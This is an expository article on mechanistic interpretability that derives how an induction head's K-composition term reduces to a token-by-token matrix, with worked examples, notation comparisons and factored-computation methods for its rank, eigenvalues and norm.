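# Reading the K-composition term of an induction head as a token-to-token matrix

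## What is an induction head, and which weights decide where it attends?

An induction head is an attention head in a transformer language model. When the current word has occurred earlier in a text, the head attends to whatever came right after that earlier occurrence and makes the model more likely to predict it again. If "Mrs" was followed by "Dursley" on the first page, an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley" the next time "Mrs" appears. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described these heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), after analysing attention-only transformers with at most two layers. Their work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to use a trained network's weights to work out what algorithm it runs.

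In a model that small, we can work out much of an induction head's behaviour from the weights without running the model on any text, because the relevant weights multiply into one matrix with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. To identify those weights, we need to know what a transformer stores at each position and how a head reads it.

### Tokens, the embedding and the residual stream

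A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. Each token has a number, and the one-hot vector for token number 700 is a list of about 50,000 entries, all zeros except for a 1 in place 700. We write $t_j$ for the one-hot vector of the token at position $j$. The embedding matrix $W_E$ has one learned column per token, so the product $W_E t_j$ picks out the column for the token at position $j$. In GPT-2 Small, a much-studied open model, each column has 768 numbers.

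Software skips the multiplication and looks the column up in a table. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* calls it "approximately never useful" to think in one-hot vectors. Token-by-token matrices are an exception, because multiplying such a matrix by a one-hot vector on each side selects the entry for one pair of tokens.

From the embedding onwards the model keeps a vector at every position, the residual stream. It starts as $x_j^0 = W_E t_j$. Every layer reads it and adds its own output to it, so that after the first attention layer

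$$x_j^1 = x_j^0 + \sum_h h(x^0)_j,$$

where the sum runs over the heads $h$ of that layer. A later layer can cancel something by adding its negative, but there is no step that overwrites the vector. The residual stream at any position is therefore a sum of pieces, and for each piece one can say which component put it there.

Ordinary transformers alternate attention layers with MLP layers, small neural networks that act on each position separately. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of their models, partly because attention heads are easier to analyze without them and partly because they had had much less success understanding MLP layers. This also keeps the algebra simple, because weights can't be multiplied through the nonlinear function inside an MLP layer. The 2021 paper also omits biases, which is harmless, and layer normalization (a rescaling of each vector before a layer reads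 it), which is slightly less so.

### An attention head in two parts

Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. For a query position $i$, the one that is attending, a head scores every key position $j$ up to and including $i$, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. The head then adds an average of what it read at the key positions, weighted by $A_{ij}$, to the residual stream at $i$.

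Four learned matrices do this. $W_Q$ turns the vector at $i$ into a query, and $W_K$ turns the vector at $j$ into a key. Both are short, typically 64 numbers, and the attention score is their dot product:

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K\, x_j = x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j.$$

$W_V$ and $W_O$ handle the content. $W_V$ compresses the vector at $j$ to 64 numbers and $W_O$ expands the result back to full width, which gives the head's output at $i$:

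$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j.$$

The four matrices matter only in pairs. The QK matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$, determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, determines what it writes when it attends there. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment. If you run an attention-only model once, record every attention weight, and then run it again with those weights frozen, the output is a linear function of the tokens, because the model's only nonlinearity is in computing the attention weights.

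In a model as wide as GPT-2 Small, each of the two matrices is 768 by 768 but has rank at most 64. Each head therefore reads from one small subspace of the residual stream and writes to another, so one head can easily write to a subspace that another head doesn't read from.

An induction head needs an OV matrix that copies, meaning that attending to "b" raises the model's prediction of "b". Many other heads also copy, and an induction head differs from them in where it attends. By the summary statistic that Elhage and colleagues used, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads, but that model had no induction heads.

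### The behaviour on a short sequence

Consider the five tokens "d a b c a", with the preceding token written under each one.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | d | a | b | c | a |
| Preceding token | none | d | a | b | c |

At position 5 the current token is "a". An induction head there attends to position 3, which holds "b", because the *preceding* token is "a", as the bottom row shows. The head then raises the prediction of "b". Matching the current token to the token at the key position would instead select position 2, which holds the earlier "a", and the OV matrix could only copy another "a".

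*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by this behaviour. On a sequence of random tokens that then repeats, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and raise that token's probability. Knowledge of English doesn't help with random tokens, so a head that merely attends to plausible next words will fail. When the current token had no earlier occurrence, the induction heads in the 2021 models attended to the first position, which held a special start token, and did almost nothing.

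The rule can make predictions worse on ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues found that as induction heads formed during training, the model became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, because both earlier cases of "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

Theorists have defined the task in more than one way, and the definitions differ when a token has occurred several times. In "a b a c a", the last "a" has two earlier occurrences, one followed by "b" and the other by "c". Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, ask for the successor of the most recent one, "c". *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) instead defines the task as finding every successor seen so far, both "b" and "c". A head that scored each position only by comparing the token before it with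 the current token would score "b" and "c" equally, so it would fit the second definition better. The score must also depend on position for the head to prefer the more recent occurrence.

### Why one attention layer is not enough

In the first layer, the residual stream at each position contains only that position's own token. The attention score between $i$ and $j$ can therefore depend on the tokens at $i$ and $j$ and, if the model encodes position, on their positions. It cannot depend on the token at $j-1$, which an induction head has to check.

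In the sequence "a b d c a", an induction head at the final "a" should attend to position 2, which holds "b". In "d b a c a", it should attend to position 4, which holds "c". But both sequences have "b" at position 2, "c" at position 4 and "a" at position 5, so a first-layer head gives position 2 the same score in both, and likewise position 4, even if it uses positional information. Whichever position scores higher, the head favors the wrong one in one of the sequences.

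One-layer models have a cruder substitute. Their heads attend to earlier tokens that, based on the training data, could plausibly follow the current one, and copy them. Elhage and colleagues found heads that respond to the fragment "R" by attending to an earlier " Ralph" and predicting "alph". This relies on associations learned in training, so it fails for pairs of tokens that weren't in the training data.

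A one-layer model can get round this limit by combining many heads, but Sanford and colleagues proved that the number of heads, times the embedding dimension, times the bits of precision, must then grow in proportion to the length of the input. Their proof uses sequences of pairs. The first member of each pair is 0, except in one pair, where it is a question mark, and the second member is a data bit, 0 or 1. The sequence ends with another question mark, and the correct final output is the data bit that followed the earlier question mark. In a single layer, the final position receives a weighted sum over all positions, and the data bits make the same contribution to that sum wherever the earlier question mark is. That contribution must preserve every data bit, since any of them might be the answer, so the amount of information it must carry grows with the length of the input. Two layers need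 only a constant number of heads and dimensions, with precision that grows as the logarithm of the length.

The theorem is about growth, and it constrains models less at the sizes people train. Twelve heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers multiply to about 147,000, while the 2,048-token context of the 2021 models contains only about a thousand such pairs. The theorem therefore does not rule out a one-layer solution at that size. The evidence that real one-layer models lack the ability comes from experiments.

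Olsson and colleagues changed the transformer architecture so that each key mixed the key at its own position with the key one position earlier, using a learned mixing weight for each head. They then measured in-context learning, which is how much better the model predicts tokens late in a text than tokens near its start. Ordinary one-layer models developed little in-context learning during training, but one-layer models with mixed keys did develop it, and deeper models with mixed keys developed it earlier than ordinary deeper models. Mixing adds little to the key except information about the preceding token, so this is good evidence that ordinary one-layer models developed little in-context learning because their keys lacked that information.

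### The previous-token head

In a standard two-layer transformer, a first-layer head adds information about the preceding token to the key. This previous-token head attends mostly to the position just before its own, whatever token is there. It can do this using position alone. The 2021 models add a sinusoidal position vector to the input of each query and key. Shifting by one position rotates this vector, and the QK matrix can learn to pick out that rotation.

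At position $j$, such a head reads the token at $j-1$ and adds a transformed copy of its embedding to the residual stream. If all its attention goes to $j-1$, then

$$x_j^1 = W_E t_j + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E t_{j-1} + \text{(output of the other first-layer heads)}.$$

In "d a b c a", position 3 now holds the embedding of "b" plus a trace of "a". A second-layer head at position 5 forms its query from the current token, "a". If its QK matrix gives a high score when the query's token matches the trace in the key, the head attends to position 3, and its OV matrix copies "b" from there. The trace is the embedding of "a" after $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ has transformed it. This generally differs from the original embedding, so the later head's weights have to fit the transformed version.

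*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no MLP layers can implement the basic induction head. In the construction, the first head's query and key matrices are zero, so it attends by relative position only, while the second head ignores position and attends by similarity of content. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* similarly uses a first head that can see only position $i-1$, which is enough for the model to form pairs of neighbouring tokens without a separate encoding of position. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the two-layer result to heads that match the last several tokens instead of one. All three results concern what weights could do. Trained heads are less exact, and the previous-token head in the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined also put some attention on the current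 token and on the token two back.

### Three kinds of composition

Composition is the general name for a later head's use of an earlier head's output. As the LessWrong post *formalizing composition* defines the three kinds, they differ in which of the later head's inputs the earlier head affects:

- In Q-composition, the earlier head's output affects the later head's queries, and so what the attending position matches with.
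- In K-composition, it affects the later head's keys, and so what each position can be matched on.
- In V-composition, it affects the later head's values, and so what information the later head moves once its attention is settled.

An induction head built on a previous-token head uses K-composition. One can also be built through Q-composition, in which the earlier head moves information about positions rather than tokens. The 2021 models add position vectors only to the inputs of queries and keys, not to the residual stream, so their heads have no direct way to move this information.

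### Two notations

The formulas above follow Elhage and colleagues, who treat a residual-stream vector as a column and multiply it by matrices from the left. Much of the code in the field, including Neel Nanda's library TransformerLens, treats vectors as rows and multiplies them by matrices from the right. The library's *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* describes this convention.

| | Elhage and colleagues | TransformerLens |
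|---|---|---|
| Shape of $W_E$ | model width × vocabulary | vocabulary × model width |
| Shape of $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ | head width × model width | model width × head width |
| Shape of $W_O$ | model width × head width | head width × model width |
| Query at position $i$ | $W_Q x_i$ | $x_i W_Q$ |
| QK matrix | $W_Q^T W_K$ | $W_Q W_K^T$ |
| OV matrix | $W_O W_V$ | $W_V W_O$ |

For the same head, the QK matrix is identical in both conventions because the two transpositions cancel, but the OV matrix is transposed. Anyone who copies a formula from the 2021 paper into code can therefore get the OV part backwards even when the QK part is right.

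The phrase "QK circuit" is used for two different matrices. In the 2021 paper it means a matrix the size of the vocabulary, with one score for every pair of tokens, which for a first-layer head is $W_E^T W_{QK} W_E$. Many later authors use it for $W_{QK}$ alone, a matrix the size of the residual stream, and say "full QK circuit" when the embeddings are included. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a width of 768, the first matrix has about 2.5 billion entries and the second about 590,000. For a second-layer head, $W_E^T W_{QK} W_E$ is only one part of the score, because the keys also contain what the first layer wrote.

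## How do the weights multiply into one token-by-token matrix?

The score that an induction head gives to a pair of positions is a product of their two residual-stream vectors with $W_{QK}$ between them. Each vector is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of the first-layer heads. Path expansion multiplies out the product, giving one term for each pairing of a component at the query position with a component at the key position. With 12 first-layer heads, each vector has 13 components, so there are 169 terms that sum to the score. The K-composition matrix comes from the one that pairs the current token's embedding with the output of the previous-token head.

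### The derivation

We start with the score of the second-layer head, which reads the residual stream after the first layer:

$$s_{ij} = (x_i^1)^T\, W_{QK}\, x_j^1.$$

On the query side we keep only the embedding of the current token, $W_E t_i$. On the key side we keep only what the previous-token head wrote at position $j$. A trained head rarely puts all its attention on one position, so we use its full output,

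$$\sum_{m \le j} A_{jm}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E t_m,$$

where $A$ is this earlier head's attention pattern and $A_{jm}$ is the weight that position $j$ gives to position $m$. Putting the two pieces into the score gives

$$(W_E t_i)^T\, W_{QK} \sum_{m \le j} A_{jm}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E t_m \;=\; \sum_{m \le j} A_{jm}\; t_i^T \left( W_E^T\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E \right) t_m.$$

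This uses two facts. Transposing a product reverses its order, so $(W_E t_i)^T$ becomes $t_i^T W_E^T$. And each $A_{jm}$ is a single number, so it can move to the front of its term. What remains between the two one-hot vectors consists entirely of trained weights, and this is the K-composition matrix:

$$M = W_E^T\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E.$$

A one-hot vector on each side selects one entry. If we write $M[a, b]$ for the entry in the row of token $a$ and the column of token $b$, the term becomes

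$$\sum_{m \le j} A_{jm}\, M[t_i, t_m],$$

and if the earlier head attends wholly to the previous position, it becomes simply $M[t_i, t_{j-1}]$.

Take the sequence "d a b c a" again, with the induction head at position 5, where the current token is "a". Suppose that $M[a, a]$ is 10 and the rest of that row is zero. The table gives the term for each key position, first for an ideal previous-token head and then for one that puts 0.7 of its attention on the previous position, 0.2 on its own and 0.1 on the position two back. (At position 2, where nothing stands two back, the spare 0.1 goes to position 1.)

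| Key position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | d | a | b | c | a |
| Entry of $M$, ideal head | $M[a,d]$ | $M[a,d]$ | $M[a,a]$ | $M[a,b]$ | $M[a,c]$ |
| Value, ideal head | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Value, imperfect head | 0 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

From position 1, the earlier head can attend only to position 1, so the entry there involves "d" even though "d" is not a preceding token. The last row has nonzero values at positions 2, 4 and 5 because the earlier head spreads its attention. The token-by-token matrix is the same in both cases.

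### Where the factor 1/√d_head belongs

Real attention heads divide the score by the square root of the head width, $d_{\text{head}}$, before the softmax. Elhage and colleagues leave this factor out of their formulas, but code has to include it. In *Interpreting a Trigram Model*, for example, Pollak scales the product of queries and keys, then applies the mask that hides later positions, and then the softmax.

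With a head width of 64, the divisor is 8. If no other terms entered the score, the softmax would turn the undivided scores above (0, 2, 7, 1 and 2) into 98% attention on position 3. Dividing by 8 shrinks the scores to between 0 and 0.875, and position 3 then receives 34%.

The factor multiplies the whole score, so it applies equally to all 169 terms. It belongs to the later head, since the earlier head's own factor was already applied in computing $A$. Dividing $M$ by 8 doesn't change its rank, the signs of its eigenvalues or which entry in a row is largest, so we can leave $M$ unscaled and divide only when comparing it with scores or attention weights from a running model.

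### The six matrices and their shapes

If we write the two products $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ as their factors, $M$ is a chain of six matrices. For a vocabulary of 50,000, a residual stream of width 768 and heads of width 64, the shapes are

$$M = \underbrace{W_E^T}_{50{,}000 \times 768}\; \underbrace{W_Q^T}_{768 \times 64}\; \underbrace{W_K}_{64 \times 768}\; \underbrace{W_O^{\text{prev}}}_{768 \times 64}\; \underbrace{W_V^{\text{prev}}}_{64 \times 768}\; \underbrace{W_E}_{768 \times 50{,}000}.$$

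The product acts on a vector from right to left. If we feed in the one-hot vector of a token "b" that the earlier head read, it passes through these stages:

| After multiplying by | Length | What the vector is |
|---|---|---|
| $W_E$ | 768 | the embedding of "b" |
| $W_V^{\text{prev}}$ | 64 | the earlier head's value vector for "b" |
| $W_O^{\text{prev}}$ | 768 | what the earlier head adds to the residual stream |
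| $W_K$ | 64 | the contribution to the later head's key |
| $W_Q^T$ | 768 | the score for each direction the querying position's vector could have |
| $W_E^T$ | 50,000 | the score for each possible current token |

The final vector is the column of $M$ for "b". For every token in the vocabulary, it gives the score between a position holding that token and a key position where the earlier head had read "b". A row of $M$ instead fixes the current token and gives its score with every token the earlier head might have read. $M[a, b]$ and $M[b, a]$ generally differ because they swap which token is the current one and which one the earlier head read.

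We can also split the product in the middle, at the later head's 64-dimensional space. There, the current token "a" gives a query, $W_Q W_E t_a$, and the token "b" gives part of a key, $W_K W_O^{\text{prev}} W_V^{\text{prev}} W_E t_b$. The entry $M[a, b]$ is the dot product of these two vectors.

### The shift by one position is in A

$M$ does not depend on position. It includes the earlier head's $W_O$ and $W_V$, but not the $W_Q$ and $W_K$ that make that head attend to the previous position. Those two matrices affect the score only through $A$.

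If we changed only the earlier head's $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so that it attended to its own position, $M$ would not change. But a large diagonal entry would now raise the score of positions that hold the current token, so the later head would attend to earlier copies of "a" instead of to the tokens that followed them. If the earlier head attended two positions back, the later head would attend two positions after each copy. Predicting where the later head attends therefore requires both $A$ and $M$.

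$M$ depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text, whereas $A$ generally depends on the text and requires running the first layer. A previous-token head's pattern, however, is nearly the same for every text.

Taylor (2024), in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, builds a toy induction head from two parts. The first, labelled "Match", combines the later head's $W_Q$ and $W_K$ with the earlier head's $W_O$ and $W_V$. It should give a number near zero for any two vectors unless they match in meaning, and an identity matrix would work. The second is an attention pattern with ones just below the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which moves everything by one position.

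However, the accompanying code applies the shift to the wrong side. It compares the token *after* the query position with the token at the key position, whereas an induction head compares the token at the query position with the one *before* the key position. The picture still looks right in Taylor's test, which uses a sequence of random vectors repeated three times, because each token is followed by the same token in every repetition. A real language model couldn't make the code's comparison, because the next token is what it has to predict.

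### What Id ⊗ A ⊗ W means

Elhage and colleagues write the same term in tensor-product notation, as $\text{Id} \otimes A \otimes W$. The notation is easier to follow for the output of a single head, which they write as $A \otimes W_{OV}$. The residual stream can be viewed as a grid $X$ with one row per position and 768 columns. The head's attention pattern $A$ mixes the rows, which moves information between positions, and its OV matrix $W_{OV}$ transforms each row separately. The result is the same in either order. The symbol $\otimes$ means that $A$ acts on positions and $W_{OV}$ acts on the vector at each position.

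The LessWrong post *understanding the tensor product formulation in transformer* works through the algebra index by index to show that any product of three matrices $ABC$ can be written as $(A \otimes C) \cdot B$, where $A$ acts on one side of $B$ and $C$ on the other.

An attention score involves two positions, so it needs three slots:

- The first says how information moved between positions before it reached the query.
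- The second says the same for the key.
- The third is the matrix that turns the two into a score.

$\text{Id}$ is the identity matrix, so it moves no information between positions. In $\text{Id} \otimes A \otimes W$, the query therefore uses information from its own position, the key uses information from wherever the earlier head attended, and $W$ compares the two. $W$ is $M$ when we apply the term to one-hot tokens, and the 768 by 768 matrix $W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ when we apply it to embeddings.

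The notation also covers more complicated induction heads. Elhage and colleagues report that some other two-layer models develop a first-layer head that attends a little further back than the previous token. They presume that this creates a term $A^{h_{-1}} \otimes A^{h_{-2}} \otimes W$, in which the query carries the token one position before the current one and the key carries the token two positions before its own. The head can then match on more than the current token.

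Compact notation is useful here partly because the object it describes is so large. The object takes one residual stream on the query side and another on the key side, and returns a score for every pair of positions. For a 2,048-token context and a width of 768, a single table of it would have about $10^{19}$ entries. The three-slot form shows that two attention patterns and one weight matrix determine all of these entries.

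The 2021 paper applies a term with the formula $A_q^T\, x W y\, A_k$, which conflicts with its definition of a head's result at position $i$ as $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. If we take both literally, a previous-token head brings the token at $j+1$ to the key at $j$, instead of the token at $j-1$. Code that uses this definition needs the transpose on $A_k$ instead of $A_q$, which gives $A_q\, x W y\, A_k^T$.

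### Virtual weights

The model stores the six factors of $M$, but not $M$ itself, and applies them one after another to particular vectors when it runs. Elhage and colleagues use the term "virtual weights" for products like $M$, which multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one. Such a product acts like a direct connection between the two layers, even when many others lie between them, because the residual stream adds up what each layer writes without transforming it.

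For K-composition, the virtual weights are $W_K W_O^{\text{prev}}$, at the centre of the chain. This product is only 64 by 64, so 4,096 numbers determine how the earlier head's output enters the later head's keys. Multiplying outward from there to the embeddings gives $M$, which expresses the same connection in terms of tokens.

A set of exercises from the Transformer Circuits Thread, written to accompany the 2021 paper, covers how to tell from such a product whether one head reads another's output, and what the product's singular values add. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. One example, small enough to work out by hand, has a 16-dimensional residual stream and heads of width 4. The first head copies dimensions 0–3 of its input into dimensions 8–11. The second head reads one of dimensions 8–11 and three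 dimensions that the first head doesn't write to. The product of the second head's value matrix and the first head's output matrix is a 4 by 4 matrix with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Its singular values are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so one dimension of information passes from the first head to the second.

The exercise concerns V-composition, but the same calculation works for K-composition with $W_K$ in place of $W_V$. If the later head's keys read all of dimensions 8–11, the product can be an identity matrix. If they read only dimensions 12–15, the product and $M$ are both all zeros, however strongly the earlier head writes.

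### The rank is at most the head width

Because the whole chain passes through 64-dimensional spaces, $M$ has rank at most 64. We can see this by grouping the six matrices into two factors:

$$M = L R, \qquad L = (W_Q W_E)^T, \qquad R = W_K\, W_O^{\text{prev}}\, W_V^{\text{prev}}\, W_E.$$

$L$ is 50,000 by 64 and $R$ is 64 by 50,000, so every row of $M$ is a weighted sum of the 64 rows of $R$.

An identity matrix would match tokens perfectly, scoring 1 when they are the same and 0 when they differ. But an identity matrix on 50,000 tokens has rank 50,000, while $M$ has rank at most 64. The best approximation of a given rank keeps the largest singular values, which Taylor gives as the Eckart–Young theorem. The identity has 50,000 singular values, all equal to 1, so even the best rank-64 approximation keeps only 64 of them and misses 99.87% of the identity, measured by squared error.

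This doesn't rule out a dominant diagonal, because each diagonal entry only has to exceed the others in its row. Suppose every token's query equals its key contribution, and these 64-dimensional vectors have length 1 and point in random directions. Every diagonal entry is then 1. The other entries are typically about 0.125 in size, and the largest of the 50,000 in a row is about 0.5. So 64 dimensions are enough to make each token's own entry the largest in its row, but not to make the others zero. In a trained model, some of the others will probably be higher than in this random case, because similar tokens tend to have similar embeddings.

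### Computing with M in factored form

Stored as 4-byte numbers, the 2.5 billion entries of $M$ take up 10 gigabytes, while the 6.4 million entries of its two factors take up about 26 megabytes. Elhage and colleagues recommend keeping such products factored wherever possible and splitting the chain at its narrowest point. TransformerLens has a class for this, *FactoredMatrix*, which holds the two factors and forms the full product only on request, with a warning in the documentation about the resources this requires.

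Many questions about $M$ can be answered from a small part of it. A single entry is the dot product of a row of $L$ with a column of $R$, which takes 64 multiplications. Computing all 50,000 diagonal entries takes 3.2 million multiplications, the same as computing one row. Answering a question about the whole matrix, such as how often the diagonal entry is the largest in its row, requires every entry, but these can be computed a thousand rows at a time, discarding each block before computing the next.

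Eigenvalues seem to require the full matrix, but they don't. An eigenvalue of $M$ is a number $\lambda$ for which some nonzero vector $u$ satisfies $Mu = \lambda u$, and Elhage and colleagues use the eigenvalues to summarize whether a matrix tends to map tokens to themselves. The shortcut is to multiply the factors in the opposite order. $RL$ is only 64 by 64, and it has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $LR$. To see why, suppose that $RLv = \lambda v$ for some nonzero $\lambda$. Multiplying both sides by $L$ gives

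$$LR\,(Lv) = L\,(RLv) = \lambda\,(Lv),$$

so $Lv$ is an eigenvector of $M$ with the same eigenvalue. It can't be the zero vector, because then $RLv$ would be zero too. The same argument works in the other direction. $M$ therefore has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues, all of which we can get from the small matrix, and at least 49,936 that are exactly zero. The standard algorithms take time proportional to the cube of the matrix's side, so working with $RL$ takes nearly 500 million times less arithmetic.

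$LR$ and $RL$ also have the same trace, which is both the sum of the diagonal entries and the sum of the eigenvalues. The average diagonal entry of $M$ is therefore the trace of a 64 by 64 matrix divided by 50,000.

### Why the same swap fails for the Frobenius norm

The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of a matrix. It is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries, and it generally changes when we swap the factors. A vocabulary of two tokens, "a" and "b", and a head of width 1 are enough to show this. Let

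$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad\text{so}\quad LR = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad RL = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In this model, the current token "a" gives a score of 1 to a position where the earlier head read "b". The norm of $LR$ is 1 and the norm of $RL$ is 0, but the eigenvalue rule still holds because both eigenvalues of $LR$ are zero.

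This happens because $RL$ is a sum over tokens, and each term combines a token's key vector with the query vector of the *same* token. The norm of $LR$ includes every pair of tokens, such as "a" and "b" here, so $RL$ can miss a strong connection between two heads if that connection doesn't match tokens with themselves. Elhage and colleagues later corrected a diagram in the 2021 paper that was affected by this mistake.

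There is a correct shortcut. The squared norm of $M$ is the trace of $M^T M$, and inside a trace we may move a factor from the front to the back:

$$\lVert M \rVert_F^2 = \text{Tr}(R^T L^T L R) = \text{Tr}\left( (L^T L)(R R^T) \right).$$

Both $L^T L$ and $R R^T$ are 64 by 64. In the two-token example, each is the single number 1, which gives the right norm. TransformerLens computes the same norm by adding up the squares of the singular values of $M$ and taking the square root.

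In pseudocode, with shapes as in the 2021 paper and `@` for matrix multiplication:

```
L = (W_Q @ W_E).T                      # 50,000 x 64, one query per token
R = W_K @ W_O_prev @ W_V_prev @ W_E    # 64 x 50,000, one key piece per token

entry       = L[a] @ R[:, b]           # M[a, b]
row         = L[a] @ R                 # M[a, :], all preceding tokens
diagonal    = sum(L * R.T, axis=1)     # M[a, a] for every token a
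eigenvalues = eig(R @ L)               # the nonzero eigenvalues of M
norm        = sqrt(trace((L.T @ L) @ (R @ R.T)))

score_term  = entry / sqrt(64)         # scale only to compare with scores
```

Here `W_Q` and `W_K` come from the induction head, and `W_O_prev` and `W_V_prev` come from the previous-token head. TransformerLens stores these arrays transposed, so the first two lines become `L = W_E @ W_Q` and `R = (W_E @ W_V_prev @ W_O_prev @ W_K).T`, and the remaining lines don't change.

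## Why does a dominant diagonal mean that the head matches the current token with a preceding one?

If the earlier head attends wholly to the previous position, the K-composition term in the attention score is the single entry $M[t_i, t_{j-1}]$. The softmax compares scores that share a query position, so when the current token is "a", each key position gets the entry in row "a" of $M$ for the token just before it. The diagonal entry $M[a,a]$ therefore appears only at positions whose preceding token is "a". If it is the largest entry in the row, the positions right after earlier occurrences of "a" get the highest scores. The current "a" doesn't create a match, because the head can't attend to the position after it.

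Softmax turns a difference between two scores into a ratio of attention weights. When the current token is "a", this term alone gives a position after "a" $e^{M[a,a]-M[a,b]}$ times as much attention as a position after "b". Only differences within a row matter, because adding 100 to every entry of row "a" adds 100 to every score and leaves the attention unchanged. A diagonal entry of 2 in a row of zeros gives a ratio of 7.4, while a diagonal entry of 6 in a row of fives gives only 2.7. Elhage and colleagues note that QK weights aren't comparable between different queries and there is no clearly right way to normalize them.

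Prefix matching is the usual name for attending to the token after an earlier copy of the current one. Olsson and colleagues call a "same-matching" matrix in the previous-token term a simple way to implement it. The inference from the matrix to this behaviour has two conditions:

- The earlier head has to attend one position back, which its attention pattern shows and $M$ doesn't.
- No other term in the score may cancel the effect. If $r_{ij}$ stands for the sum of all the other terms, a matching position $j$ gets a higher score than a position $k$ only when $M[a,a] - M[a,t_{k-1}]$ is larger than $r_{ik} - r_{ij}$. A term that adds the same amount at every position is harmless, however large it is. A term that favours $k$ by 7 outweighs a margin of 6.

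A head can also do prefix matching without a dominant diagonal in $M$, so the absence of one does not rule out prefix matching. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a Q-composition mechanism in which the first layer matches tokens and passes on a position, so the tokens have already been compared before the later head computes its score.

In other kinds of model, an induction head may match on a token other than the current one. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examines masked diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides. The query position holds a mask token, whose embedding is the same at every gap and so can't be used to identify what to match. The induction heads compare a neighbouring token on the query side with the corresponding neighbour on the key side. The diagonal of $M$ doesn't describe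 that comparison, because $M$ uses the current token's own embedding on the query side.

### The five-token example

Take "d a b c a" again, with the induction head at position 5. Let $M$ be 6 everywhere on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, where the 6 already includes the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. The earlier head puts 0.9 of its attention on the previous position and 0.1 on its own, except at position 1, where all of its attention goes to position 1.

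| Key position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | d | a | b | c | a |
| Preceding token | none | d | a | b | c |
| From the previous position | none | 0.9 × 0 | 0.9 × 6 | 0.9 × 0 | 0.9 × 0 |
| From its own position | 1 × 0 | 0.1 × 6 | 0.1 × 0 | 0.1 × 0 | 0.1 × 6 |
| Score | 0 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Attention | 0.4% | 0.8% | 97.5% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

To get the last row, we exponentiate the scores, which gives 1, 1.82, 221.4, 1 and 1.82, and divide each by their sum, 227. The head puts about 0.975 of its attention on "b".

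Positions 2 and 5 score 0.6 because they hold "a" themselves and, in the earlier head, each position attends a little to itself. This takes almost no attention away from "b" here. If each position instead split its attention equally between itself and the previous position, "b" and both copies of "a" would all score 3, and each would get about 32% of the attention.

A weak previous-token head can also make the later head's score for a match depend on how far into the text the match occurs. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) analyses a construction in which the first-layer score is 1 for the previous position and 0 for every other. At position $t$, the previous token then gets a share $e/(t+e-1)$ of the attention, which is 23% at position 10 and 0.3% at position 1,000. A diagonal entry of fixed size therefore adds proportionally less to the later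 head's score as $t$ grows.

When the current token has occurred twice before, the earlier head at the second successor also attends a little to the first occurrence, and both attention weights multiply the same diagonal entry. If the first successor is at position 10, the second scores higher than the first when it is at most four positions later, and lower when it is further away. This difference comes entirely from the earlier head's attention pattern.

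### What other patterns in the matrix would do

We can see what the diagonal contributes by changing only $M$ and keeping the sequence and the earlier head fixed. The table gives the attention from the final "a".

| Pattern of $M$ | d | a | b | c | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere | 0.4% | 0.8% | 97.5% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| −6 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere | 32.2% | 17.7% | 0.1% | 32.2% | 17.7% |
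| The same value everywhere | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 6 at $M[a,b]$, 0 in the rest of row "a" | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 97.9% | 0.4% |

A negative diagonal makes the head avoid attending to whatever followed the current token earlier. With a flat matrix, attention is uniform whether the shared value is 0 or 1,000. In the last row, the large entry pairs "a" with a different token, "b". The head then attends to "c", the token that followed "b", and its OV matrix copies "c". The head still matches the current token with a preceding one, but through a learned association between "a" and "b" rather than repetition.

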